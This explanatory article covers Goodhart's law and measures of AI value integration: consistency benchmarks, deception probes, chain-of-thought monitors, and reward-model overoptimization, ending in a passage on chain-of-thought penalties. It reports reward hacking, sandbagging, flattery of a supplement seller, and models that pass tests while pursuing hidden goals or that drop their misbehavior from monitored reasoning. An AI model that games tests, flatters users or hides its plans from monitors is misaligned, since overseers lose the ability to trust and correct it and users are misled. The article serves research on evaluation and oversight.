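# Goodhart's law and the measures of value integration in AI training

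## What value integration means and how it is measured

Value integration is the degree to which an AI model's stated values guide its reasoning and conduct across situations, whether or not anyone is watching. The models discussed here are large language models, which companies train first to predict text, using very large amounts of it, and then to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. When asked, most say they value honesty and fairness. Developers want to know how far they can rely on such statements, because the models increasingly work without a person reading each step.

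Researchers look for evidence of value integration with three kinds of tools. Consistency tests compare a model's answers across different wordings and settings. Probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal computations. Chain-of-thought monitors use a second model to read the reasoning that the first one writes before it answers. These tools are integration measures when people take their scores as evidence of value integration. Each can also become a target of training, and under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

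"Value integration" is not a standard term. Most researchers write about alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend), honesty or deception. Their experiments usually test something narrower than values in general, such as whether a probe can detect a model that is following an order to lie, so the results are only indirect evidence about value integration.

### Stated values and surface compliance

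Suppose a model says it values honesty, and a user asks it whether a certain herbal supplement shortens colds. Good trials found no effect, and the model learned of them in training. When asked plainly, it answers no. The framing might then change. The user might mention that she sells the supplement and has put her savings into it. The shop that runs the assistant might have written a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that casts the model as a cheerful salesman. The question might also come in German, as a request for a two-page leaflet, or as one step of an automated job whose output nobody seems to be reading.

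If honesty guides the model, its tone may change between these cases, but the substance of its answer should stay the same. A model that merely complies has learned what honest answers look like in the settings where someone graded them. It answers the plain question correctly, perhaps adding that it cares about the truth, but falsely tells the shopkeeper that her product works.

Both models give the same answer to the plain question, so a test has to find a situation where their answers would differ. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a related contrast. It showed nine models a series of choices by a fictional user in which a moral value always went with a trivial feature. For example, the user might always prefer a harmless, formally worded option to a just, informally worded one. It then swapped the pairing and asked which option the user would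 pick. Over 12,000 such questions, the models followed the value about 30 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. The result concerns how models interpret other people's values and doesn't show what values the models themselves have. The design is still useful because it separates the value from the surface feature, and while the two always occur together, behavior is no evidence for one over the other.

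### How training can produce one without the other

Much of an assistant's manner comes from reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and a grader gives each one a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that checks a sum, or another model. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input.

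A policy that chases reward without restraint can drift into odd or degenerate text. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this round of training. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where β sets the price of departure. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each possible output, multiply the policy's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, then add up the results. It is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model says "no effect" 90 percent of the time and "works" 10 percent, and the new policy splits evenly, the divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms).

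This formula has no term for values. The grader rewards what it can check, which in the simplest case is the final answer to the questions the developer thought to include. This training may well produce a model that cares about accuracy in every setting, but it may equally produce one that has learned which questions are graded. Both models would earn the same reward on the graded questions.

### Consistency tests

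A consistency test measures how well a model's answers agree when it is asked one question in several forms. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, an early statement of the idea, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) measured agreement across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and between translations in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For the supplement, the test would compare the model's answer to the plain question with its answers to a reworded version, a German version and a question about whether pharmacies should recommend the product, and with the view it takes in an essay.

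The researchers' own dataset had just over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting translations, and covered public issues from euthanasia to national parks. GPT-4 generated the questions, and the researchers and hired annotators checked samples of them. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave to supporting and to opposing the issue. They then found the distribution closest to all the answers in a group and averaged each answer's distance from it, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. A score of zero means the answers were all the same, and a model that swings from full support to full opposition scores about 0.46.

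Models with 34 billion parameters or more were fairly consistent, about as consistent as the 165 human participants or more so. Across related questions on U.S. topics, where a lower score means more consistent answers, people averaged 0.29, the chat version of Llama 3 (an open model from Meta) 0.19, and its base version, which has had no training as an assistant, 0.12. The chat model's scores varied widely by topic, from near 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia. Models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones.

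The base model's low figure means that a program that had only learned to continue text was more consistent than the one whose developer had trained it to behave well, but few people would conclude that the base model has firmer values. Moore and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient, since a model would also need the right values to be consistent about. An assistant that told every customer, in every language, that the supplement works would have a perfect score. Consistency is not always necessary either, because some uses, such as simulating a varied population of survey respondents, require a model to change its answers.

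A harder test is to lean on the model. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, took 114,745 pairs of prompts from sections of English Wikipedia that deal with controversies. One prompt in each pair asks the model to explain why it believes one side of the issue, and the other prompt asks why it believes the opposite. In the supplement case the pair would be a request to explain why the product works and a request to explain why it does not. A judge model rates the two replies from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the benchmark converts the average into a score from 0 to 100:

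score = 100 × (average rating + 2) / 4.

The judge does not assess whether the stance is good, so a model can score high on values that most people would reject. Two refusals count as full agreement, so a model can also raise its score by refusing.

Scores varied widely between developers. Three of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 66 and 69, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.6 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5. Written reasoning before the answer helped some models and not others. Alibaba's large Qwen3 model scored 42.9 in its ordinary version and 57.4 in its reasoning version, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 68. On sample pairs the researchers wrote to agree fully, human annotators gave 99 and the judge model gave 81.5, so a score near 70 is closer to the practical maximum than to the middle of the scale.

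The only base model in the *VAL-Bench* results came last, with 7.4, whereas base models had done best in the earlier study. The two studies tested different models, but the difference in questions probably matters more. A model with an even, weak leaning does well when a neutral question is asked in several wordings. But a text predictor may go along with a prompt that presupposes an opinion and asks for reasons. "Consistency" therefore covers at least two properties, steadiness under rewording and resistance to leading questions, and the shopkeeper's question mainly tests resistance. Low scores may also arise because a model takes such a prompt as a request to argue one side, which need not be a fault on a contested political question. It would be harder to excuse on a factual question like the one about colds.

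The values a model appears to prioritize can also depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested five small open models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. The study used the models' short choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each of 301 values. It used a rating method that game companies use to rank players, in which a value's rating rises when the model picks the action it supports. The researchers then asked the same models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important values first, and derived a second ranking from how early each value appeared. The two rankings correlated only weakly. Rankings from answers with 5 arguments also agreed poorly with those from answers with 10 or 20. Alignment training improved consistency modestly and unevenly.

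This evidence is limited. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the long-form ranking depends on their following an instruction to sort arguments by importance, which small models may do badly. The weak correlation could also come from noise in the two measurements, even if the underlying preference is stable. Still, the result is evidence against the common practice of reporting a model's answers to a multiple-choice survey as its values, because deployed assistants mostly write at length.

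All three studies compare one test-like setting with another, so none shows how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved. They also don't examine why a model behaves as it does. A model might give the shopkeeper the right answer because it values honesty or because it has learned that questions about supplements call for a disclaimer.

### Probes

Probes try to get behind the answer. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, and these numbers are the model's activations. In the largest version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, there are 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per word fragment in the main stream that runs between them. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes one such list *h*, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a value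 between 0 and 1:

probability of deception = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Researchers find the weights *w* by running the model on examples they have labelled honest or deceptive and fitting the classifier to the recorded activations. For the supplement, the probe would read the activations at the end of the model's reply and return a number such as 0.93.

Researchers usually grade the probe itself by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes. The models answered factual questions under instructions either to be honest or to give false answers, and the probes scored 0.998 or better at every size.

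He then had the models answer in eight different styles, such as pirate speech and formal academic prose, and probes on the largest model fell to chance. Probes whose training data included four of the styles recovered to an average of about 0.98 on the other four. Probes transferred less well between kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on the instructed falsehoods scored 0.147 on a set where the model's answer contradicted its own apparent belief, which is far enough below 0.5 to mean that the probe ranked most pairs backwards.

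In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labeled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite being instructed to lie. The probe scored these the same as the real lies. It may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but a simpler explanation also fits: the probe had learned to recognize the instruction. Such a probe would be little help in the shopkeeper conversation, where nobody tells the model to lie.

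*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem. Suppose a researcher fits a "truth" probe only on cases where the true answer is also the prescribed answer, meaning the one the model is supposed to give. The two sets of labels are then identical, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe are the same classifier, and nothing in the fitting data favors one description over the other. Where the prescribed answer is false, the two sets of labels are opposites, so the two AUROCs must add up to one. An AUROC of 0.1 for detecting truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting the prescribed answer.

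Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a probe, or classifier on activations, can generalize only if a model's various deceptions share some internal mechanism, and that whether they do is an empirical question. Measuring honesty as a general disposition requires even more. Kumar's probes concern lies that a model was instructed to tell, and it would take further evidence to show that any single direction in the activations corresponds to caring about the truth.

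### Chain-of-thought monitors

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A CoT monitor is a second model that reads this reasoning and flags misbehavior. In the supplement case, the model might write that the trials found nothing but that the user would be upset to hear it, and the monitor might then flag the cheerful answer that follows. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI already uses such monitors to catch reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designer did not intend), and suggest that the method may also help in understanding a model's goals and values.

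Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from its chain of thought. The text has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to be able to understand it. Faithfulness is a stricter requirement, because the text would have to reflect all of the model's actual computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies long numbers and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that already knows this fact doesn't need to see it written.

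The usual score is g-mean², which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, write simply as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the bad cases and clears 80 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags nothing or flags everything scores 0, because one of the two rates is 0. Flagging at random half the time scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Xiong and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct answers and proper format. Its average score peaked at 0.54 after training on a mix of mathematics, code and science, and at 0.64 when training on instruction following came afterwards.

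Computing the score requires knowing which cases are bad. A common method is to add an influence to the prompt and measure whether it changes the model's answers. For example, an experimenter could ask a model the supplement question 30 times as it stands and 30 times with a remark that the user sells the product. If the share of "it works" answers rises from 10 to 70 percent, the remark has an effect of 0.6, and a good monitor should be able to tell from the reasoning when the remark affected the answer. Because the experimenter controls the remark, the label does not depend on guessing what the model intended.

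The method is unreliable when the planted influence has little effect. If the effect is zero or negative, the monitor has nothing to detect and g-mean² is meaningless, and with 30 samples on each side, chance will make some null effects look positive. Guan and colleagues traced an apparent loss of monitorability late in one large training run to this problem. The test measured whether the monitor could detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so there was little to detect. They now use 60 percent of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the rest to compute the score. They report no result when fewer than a tenth of the questions pass.

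Another approach does not rely on misbehavior. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a model rate a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. Emmons and colleagues present this as a measure of ordinary behavior, to use alongside stress tests in which models try to evade a monitor.

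A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor misses whatever the model doesn't write down. At present, models handle complicated plans much less well when they can't write them out, which limits how much the monitor misses. But a model needs no plan to tell a shopkeeper what she would like to hear, so the monitor could still miss that behavior.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers normally validate a measure by testing it on cases where the truth is known, such as by checking a thermometer in boiling water. For value integration, they have no set of models, or even of single conversations, that they can confidently label as showing integrated values or lacking them.

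Suppose the assistant tells the shopkeeper that her supplement shortens colds. The transcript could have several explanations. The model may represent the claim as false and aim to make her believe it. It may have acquired a habit of agreeing with people who have a stake in the answer, without any estimate of what she believes. It may have read the remark about her savings as the opening of a sales role-play, or it may have the facts wrong. The model knowingly acts against its stated value only in the first case, but the words are the same in all four. Whether a transcript shows knowing misalignment depends on the model that produced it and on what that model would have done in other circumstances, so the transcript alone often cannot settle the question. A sentence of explicit scheming in the chain of thought can settle it, but without one the case is ambiguous, so the examples people can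 label with confidence tend to be the ones that any monitor would catch.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe these difficulties for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They first distinguish strategy from reflex. A model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice does mislead Alice, but probably by reflex, as an opossum misleads a predator by playing dead. Showing that the behavior is strategic would require varying what the target believes and checking whether the behavior adjusts.

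Role-play also makes honesty harder to measure, since experimenters often obtain lies by placing a model in a fictional scene. In one such test, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its ramrod posture. When the researchers showed the same model prompts from that collection and asked for the writer's most likely job, it very often guessed AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. The test's rules count an answer that contradicts the facts of the scene as dishonest, though it may be closer to an actor's line than to a lie.

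Prompts can also change what a model believes, if it can be said to have beliefs. When told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini maintained this under questioning and gave it up only when faced with strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. It did not maintain the identity in the same way when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Its false statement under the first prompt may therefore have been sincere. A test that establishes what a model believes in one conversation, then counts a contradictory statement in another as a lie, could mistake a change in belief for dishonesty.

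These difficulties reflect a general problem with inferring what an agent thinks from how it behaves. Observers who know what an agent wants and what it does can often work out what it believes. With animals, they can usually assume an interest in food or safety. With a language model, they are unsure of both its aims and its beliefs. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are statements, so observers cannot check what it says against what it does. They have somewhat more evidence when a model uses tools and edits files.

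One remedy is to use the model's chain of thought to label its responses as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but doubt it will work in the long term, because any deception the model does not reveal in its chain of thought is labeled honest. A probe that scored perfectly against these labels might detect only the words models use when they scheme openly. Fine-tuning a model to hold a particular false belief does not help much either, since researchers must still establish whether the model holds that belief.

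Value integration is harder to label than deception, because its definition covers conduct across situations, including unobserved ones, and no single labelled example could capture that. Researchers can label narrower events, such as an answer that changed when a hint appeared, a program that tampered with its own tests, or a statement that contradicts a documented fact. So most of the experiments on training against a measure deal with reward hacking, lying, or hallucination (confident statements that the model has made up).

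## How optimization separates a measure from what it measures

An imperfect measure can work well as long as nobody selects for high scores on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities. Campbell's law, which may be older than Goodhart's, is a similar claim about social statistics: the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people corrupt it.

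In AI development, the pressure in Goodhart's law is optimization pressure, the extent to which training or selection favors models that score well on a measure. Goodhart's sentence doesn't explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four kinds of failure

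Regressional failure comes from error in the score. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of the shop assistant, gives each a consistency test and keeps the top scorer. A version can score well because it holds its positions steadily, or because the test happened to contain questions that suit it. Both probably helped the winner, so it is probably less steady than its score suggests. Every inexact measure has this flaw, but it is mild because the top scorer is still the best choice, and a developer who knows the size of the error can correct for it. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, rates regressional failure the easiest kind to overcome.

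In extremal failure, selection pushes the model into a range where the old relationship between the measure and its target no longer holds. Suppose researchers fit a deception probe to the activations behind ordinary honest and deceptive replies. Training that favors low deception scores may move the activations far from anything in the fitting data, where the probe will still return a score but the data no longer support it. Kumar's probes fell to chance when the model merely changed its writing style, which shows that a small shift can be enough. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this failure. The measure may have been a simplification that was accurate only within a limited range, as a straight line can fit a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between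 regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

Causal failure occurs when someone produces the sign of a property without producing the property itself. For example, a model's chain of thought might sometimes mention the user's right to accurate information, and honest answers might usually follow. A CoT monitor might reasonably treat the remark as a good sign, and a developer might then train the model to include it every time. If a concern for accuracy had caused both the remark and the honest answers, adding the remark alone would not make the answers more honest. Using the remark to select among existing transcripts would have been safer, because in those it still correlates with honesty.

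Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goal. If a model had a goal its developers did not share, and could distinguish a consistency test from a real conversation, it might answer consistently in the test and then tell the shopkeeper whatever served that goal. Manheim and Garrabrant also place the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the money. This is a closer parallel to training with a reward, because the incentive itself creates the conflicting goal.

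The four kinds of error often occur together but call for different remedies. A developer who assumes that all error is regressional will be too optimistic, as a small calculation can show.

### Picking the best of n

The numbers in this part are illustrations and describe no real model. Let V be a candidate's value integration, E the error of the measure, and M = V + E the score. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

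expected V given M = M / 2.

On average, half of a high score is error, because V and E have equal variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the share that comes from V in general as Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). Cutting the error variance to a quarter would raise that share to 80 percent.

If we draw 100 candidates and keep the one with the highest score, the winner's score averages about 3.55 and its integration about 1.77. Selecting with a perfect measure would give an integration of 2.51. Selecting with the noisy measure is still useful, since the chance that the winner is worse than the average candidate is only 1 in 101. But treating the winner's score as its integration overstates its integration by a factor of two. The score is also a much weaker guide to differences among the highest-scoring candidates. M and V correlate at 0.71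 over the whole population but only at about 0.30 within the top 1 percent of scores.

Researchers call this procedure best-of-n selection. They often apply it to single answers: the model writes n answers to a prompt, and a scorer picks one. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones is then

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence can be derived by ranking every possible answer from 0 to 1 by score. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n falls at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation ignores ties, which can only lower the result. For n = 100 the divergence is 3.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and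 each doubling of a large n adds about 0.7.

Random error in a measure does less harm than error that lets some candidates score well by appearance alone. Suppose 1 percent of candidates reach the top score this way, though their integration is only average. Choosing the highest scorer from a pool of n candidates will select one of them whenever the pool contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

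| Candidates (n) | Divergence (nats) | Winner's V, random error only | Chance of an impostor in the pool | Winner's V, with impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.09 | 9.6% | 0.98 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.39 | 22% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.65 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 2.15 | 99% | 0.01 |

A larger pool always helps when the measure has only random error. When there are also impostors, the winner is best with a pool of about 25 candidates, and by 500 the selection achieves almost nothing, even though the winning score keeps rising. Validation might not have revealed the problem, because a developer who checked the measure on 50 random candidates would more likely than not have found no impostors.

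*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an even smaller example, with three possible answers to one prompt. Two are common, with probabilities of 49 percent each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 percent and an acceptability of 0.4. The reward puts 60 percent of its weight on acceptability and the rest on an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has in full. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. Reward and acceptability have a correlation of almost 0.9 under the original probabilities, but a policy that only maximizes the reward will always give the third answer, which is the worst.

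### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in language models. They studied reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. These scores reflect general preference, so neither these experiments nor the follow-ups below measure values or honesty.

Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3-style language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the results throughout.

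The proxy's score kept going up. The gold score rose, peaked and declined. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain per unit of distance, and β sets how fast the proxy's failures reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the optimized model is no better than the one it started from. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats, and the prediction held. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

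Larger proxies and more data both helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Making the policy larger changed little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, though its gold score reached a higher peak. Divergence in nats therefore can't be used on its own to compare how much different methods have optimized.

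The KL penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would have. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also used the curves to work out which kind of failure was responsible. If random error were the only problem, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Instead it fell, and they attributed most of the decline to extremal failure, as answers drifted away from the ones the proxy had learned from. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could. That warning matters more now, because models have become much more capable since 2022.

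Later work has found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold model.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected among as many as 8,192 answers. The best attainable gain in gold reward grew roughly in proportion to

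√min(ln C, K),

where C is the number of comparisons and K the divergence in nats. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. The part about K has a simple meaning: if quality follows a normal distribution, no selection that costs K nats can raise its average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. At 3.6 nats the ceiling is 2.69, and picking the best of 100 with a perfect measure gets to 2.51. The part about C matters more in practice. Once K passes roughly ln C, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm, and buying more data is a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √ln C by only 41 percent.

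The rule held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, and held nearly as well when noise flipped a third of the labels. But with the smallest proxy, the data did not show whether √ln C or ln C fit better, and the experiments did not use human judges or train a policy. If something similar applies to integration measures, a measure fitted to a few hundred confident labels for deception could support only modest selection, and such labels are scarce.

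*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four courses the true reward can take under optimization: it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. The paper calls the turning point in the second case the hacking threshold. A developer would like to stop there, but finding the threshold requires some access to the true reward, which nobody has for value integration. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the true reward hovered near zero while a proxy that rewarded surface features of legal reasoning climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers.

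Several remedies slow the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike typical ones. Its results kept improving as n grew, while those of ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse. The penalty should work better against strange answers than against bad answers that look normal. Another remedy is to draw an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidates in each of 60 test cases. It helped modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

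Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgments as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Retraining counteracts the extremal part of the failure but does not reduce the regressional part. Because the gain is logarithmic in k, each additional round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also stresses these diminishing returns.

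### Heavy-tailed error

The rationale for a KL penalty is that a reward model is reliable for outputs like those it has seen, so a policy that stays close to the reference model should be safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this holds depends on how often the reward model's error takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential. Earthquake energies are heavy-tailed, unlike the errors of a kitchen scale, so one earthquake can release more energy than thousands of others combined.

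Suppose the error in a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², so that one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy could raise that frequency to one in 100,000 without changing anything else. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the reference model would be about 0.00015 nats. If the error were normally distributed with variance 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. When the error is heavy-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero and the true value of the outputs stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Strengthening the KL penalty can't rule it out, because the penalty on these policies is close to zero.

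If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL divergence penalty makes the true value grow without bound. Heavy-tailed error also causes problems without a KL penalty, when a developer keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the true value of those outputs falls back to the average, given slightly stronger conditions on the tails.

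El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by studying the correlation between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. All this work assumes independence, which is doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues concede for their own light-tailed results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account without this assumption.

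Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for texts with unusually high rewards. The reward distributions looked consistent with light tails. The best text the search found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models but less so about others, and the tests measured only rewards, so the error has to be inferred.

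Most integration measures are also safe from the extreme case for a simpler reason, which is that their scores have a maximum. A probe's output cannot exceed 1, and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100. One output in 100,000 then has almost no effect on the average. (A developer who trained on the probe's raw sum, before the step that squeezes it between 0 and 1, would lose this protection.)

A maximum does not stop impostors, which are answers that score well without having the quality the score is meant to measure. If the reference model produces impostors with probability q, a policy that produces nothing else has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from it. That is 4.6 nats for a rate of 1 percent, only slightly more than picking the best of 100, and 20.7 nats for a rate of one in a billion. A KL penalty therefore protects fairly well against impostors that the reference model almost never produces,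 but badly against common ones, which may well include answers that sound principled but aren't.

### Where the pressure comes from

A measure can put pressure on a model by several routes, and developers may not think of all of them as training on the measure. The routes differ in how much freedom they give the optimizer: how wide a range it can search, and whether the score can steer the search as it goes. Ranked from most freedom to least, they are:

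1. A reward term. The developer adds the probe's or the monitor's score to the reward, and the algorithm adjusts billions of parameters over many steps, each starting from the result of the last. This can reach outputs that the original model would practically never have written. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty, while under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. A reward on the final answer can even change reasoning that nobody graded, an effect called spillover.

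2. Data filtering. The developer scores possible training examples and trains only on those that pass. One round of this resembles best-of-n, because it can only choose among texts that already exist. If the newly trained model then writes the next batch of candidates, the rounds build on each other as generations do in evolution, and filtering comes closer to a reward term.

3. Choice of checkpoint or recipe. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in training, and a recipe is the combination of data and settings that produced it. A developer who compares twenty of them and releases the top scorer is running best-of-20. The score has not shaped any of the candidates, and the pool is small. Merely rejecting models that fail a test applies less pressure still. But a team that reads the score, changes the recipe and tries again for six months is doing the optimizer's work by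 hand.

4. Imitation of earlier models. The developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. Nobody has to compute the measure, so no new search takes place. If the old model owed its place to a high score, however, the new one can inherit whatever produced that score, including habits that only look good.

This ranking assumes ordinary use of each route, and heavy use of a lower-ranked route can have more effect than light use of a higher-ranked one. Their effects also add up. A company might truthfully say that its assistant's reward never included a deception probe, even though it had used the same probe to filter the training data and later to choose which checkpoint to release. The assistant's low deception score would then reflect two rounds of selection for that score, so the company could not treat it as independent evidence of honesty.

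## Penalizing what a model writes in its chain of thought

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalties based on a chain-of-thought monitor reduced misbehavior at first, but under stronger pressure the misbehavior continued and the reasoning stopped revealing it. The misbehavior was reward hacking on programming tasks, for example making the tests pass without writing the program they were meant to check. Most later experiments on the subject also concern reward hacking, a few concern flattery, bias or sandbagging, and none measures a model's values in general.

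An invented example shows how a penalty can work at first and then fail. Suppose the shop assistant's reward is its customers' rating, which averages 1 when the assistant says the supplement works and 0.4 when it tells the truth. The developer subtracts 0.8 whenever a monitor finds a plan to please the customer in the chain of thought. An honest reply then earns 0.4, while a flattering reply earns 0.2 if the reasoning mentions the plan and 1 if it doesn't. If the model almost never flatters without mentioning the plan, early training makes it more honest, which is an improvement. But reinforcement learning keeps sampling replies, and once a flattering reply turns up whose reasoning doesn't mention the plan, it outscores the other two kinds. Raising the penalty from 0.8 to 8 doesn't help, because that kind of reply never incurs it.

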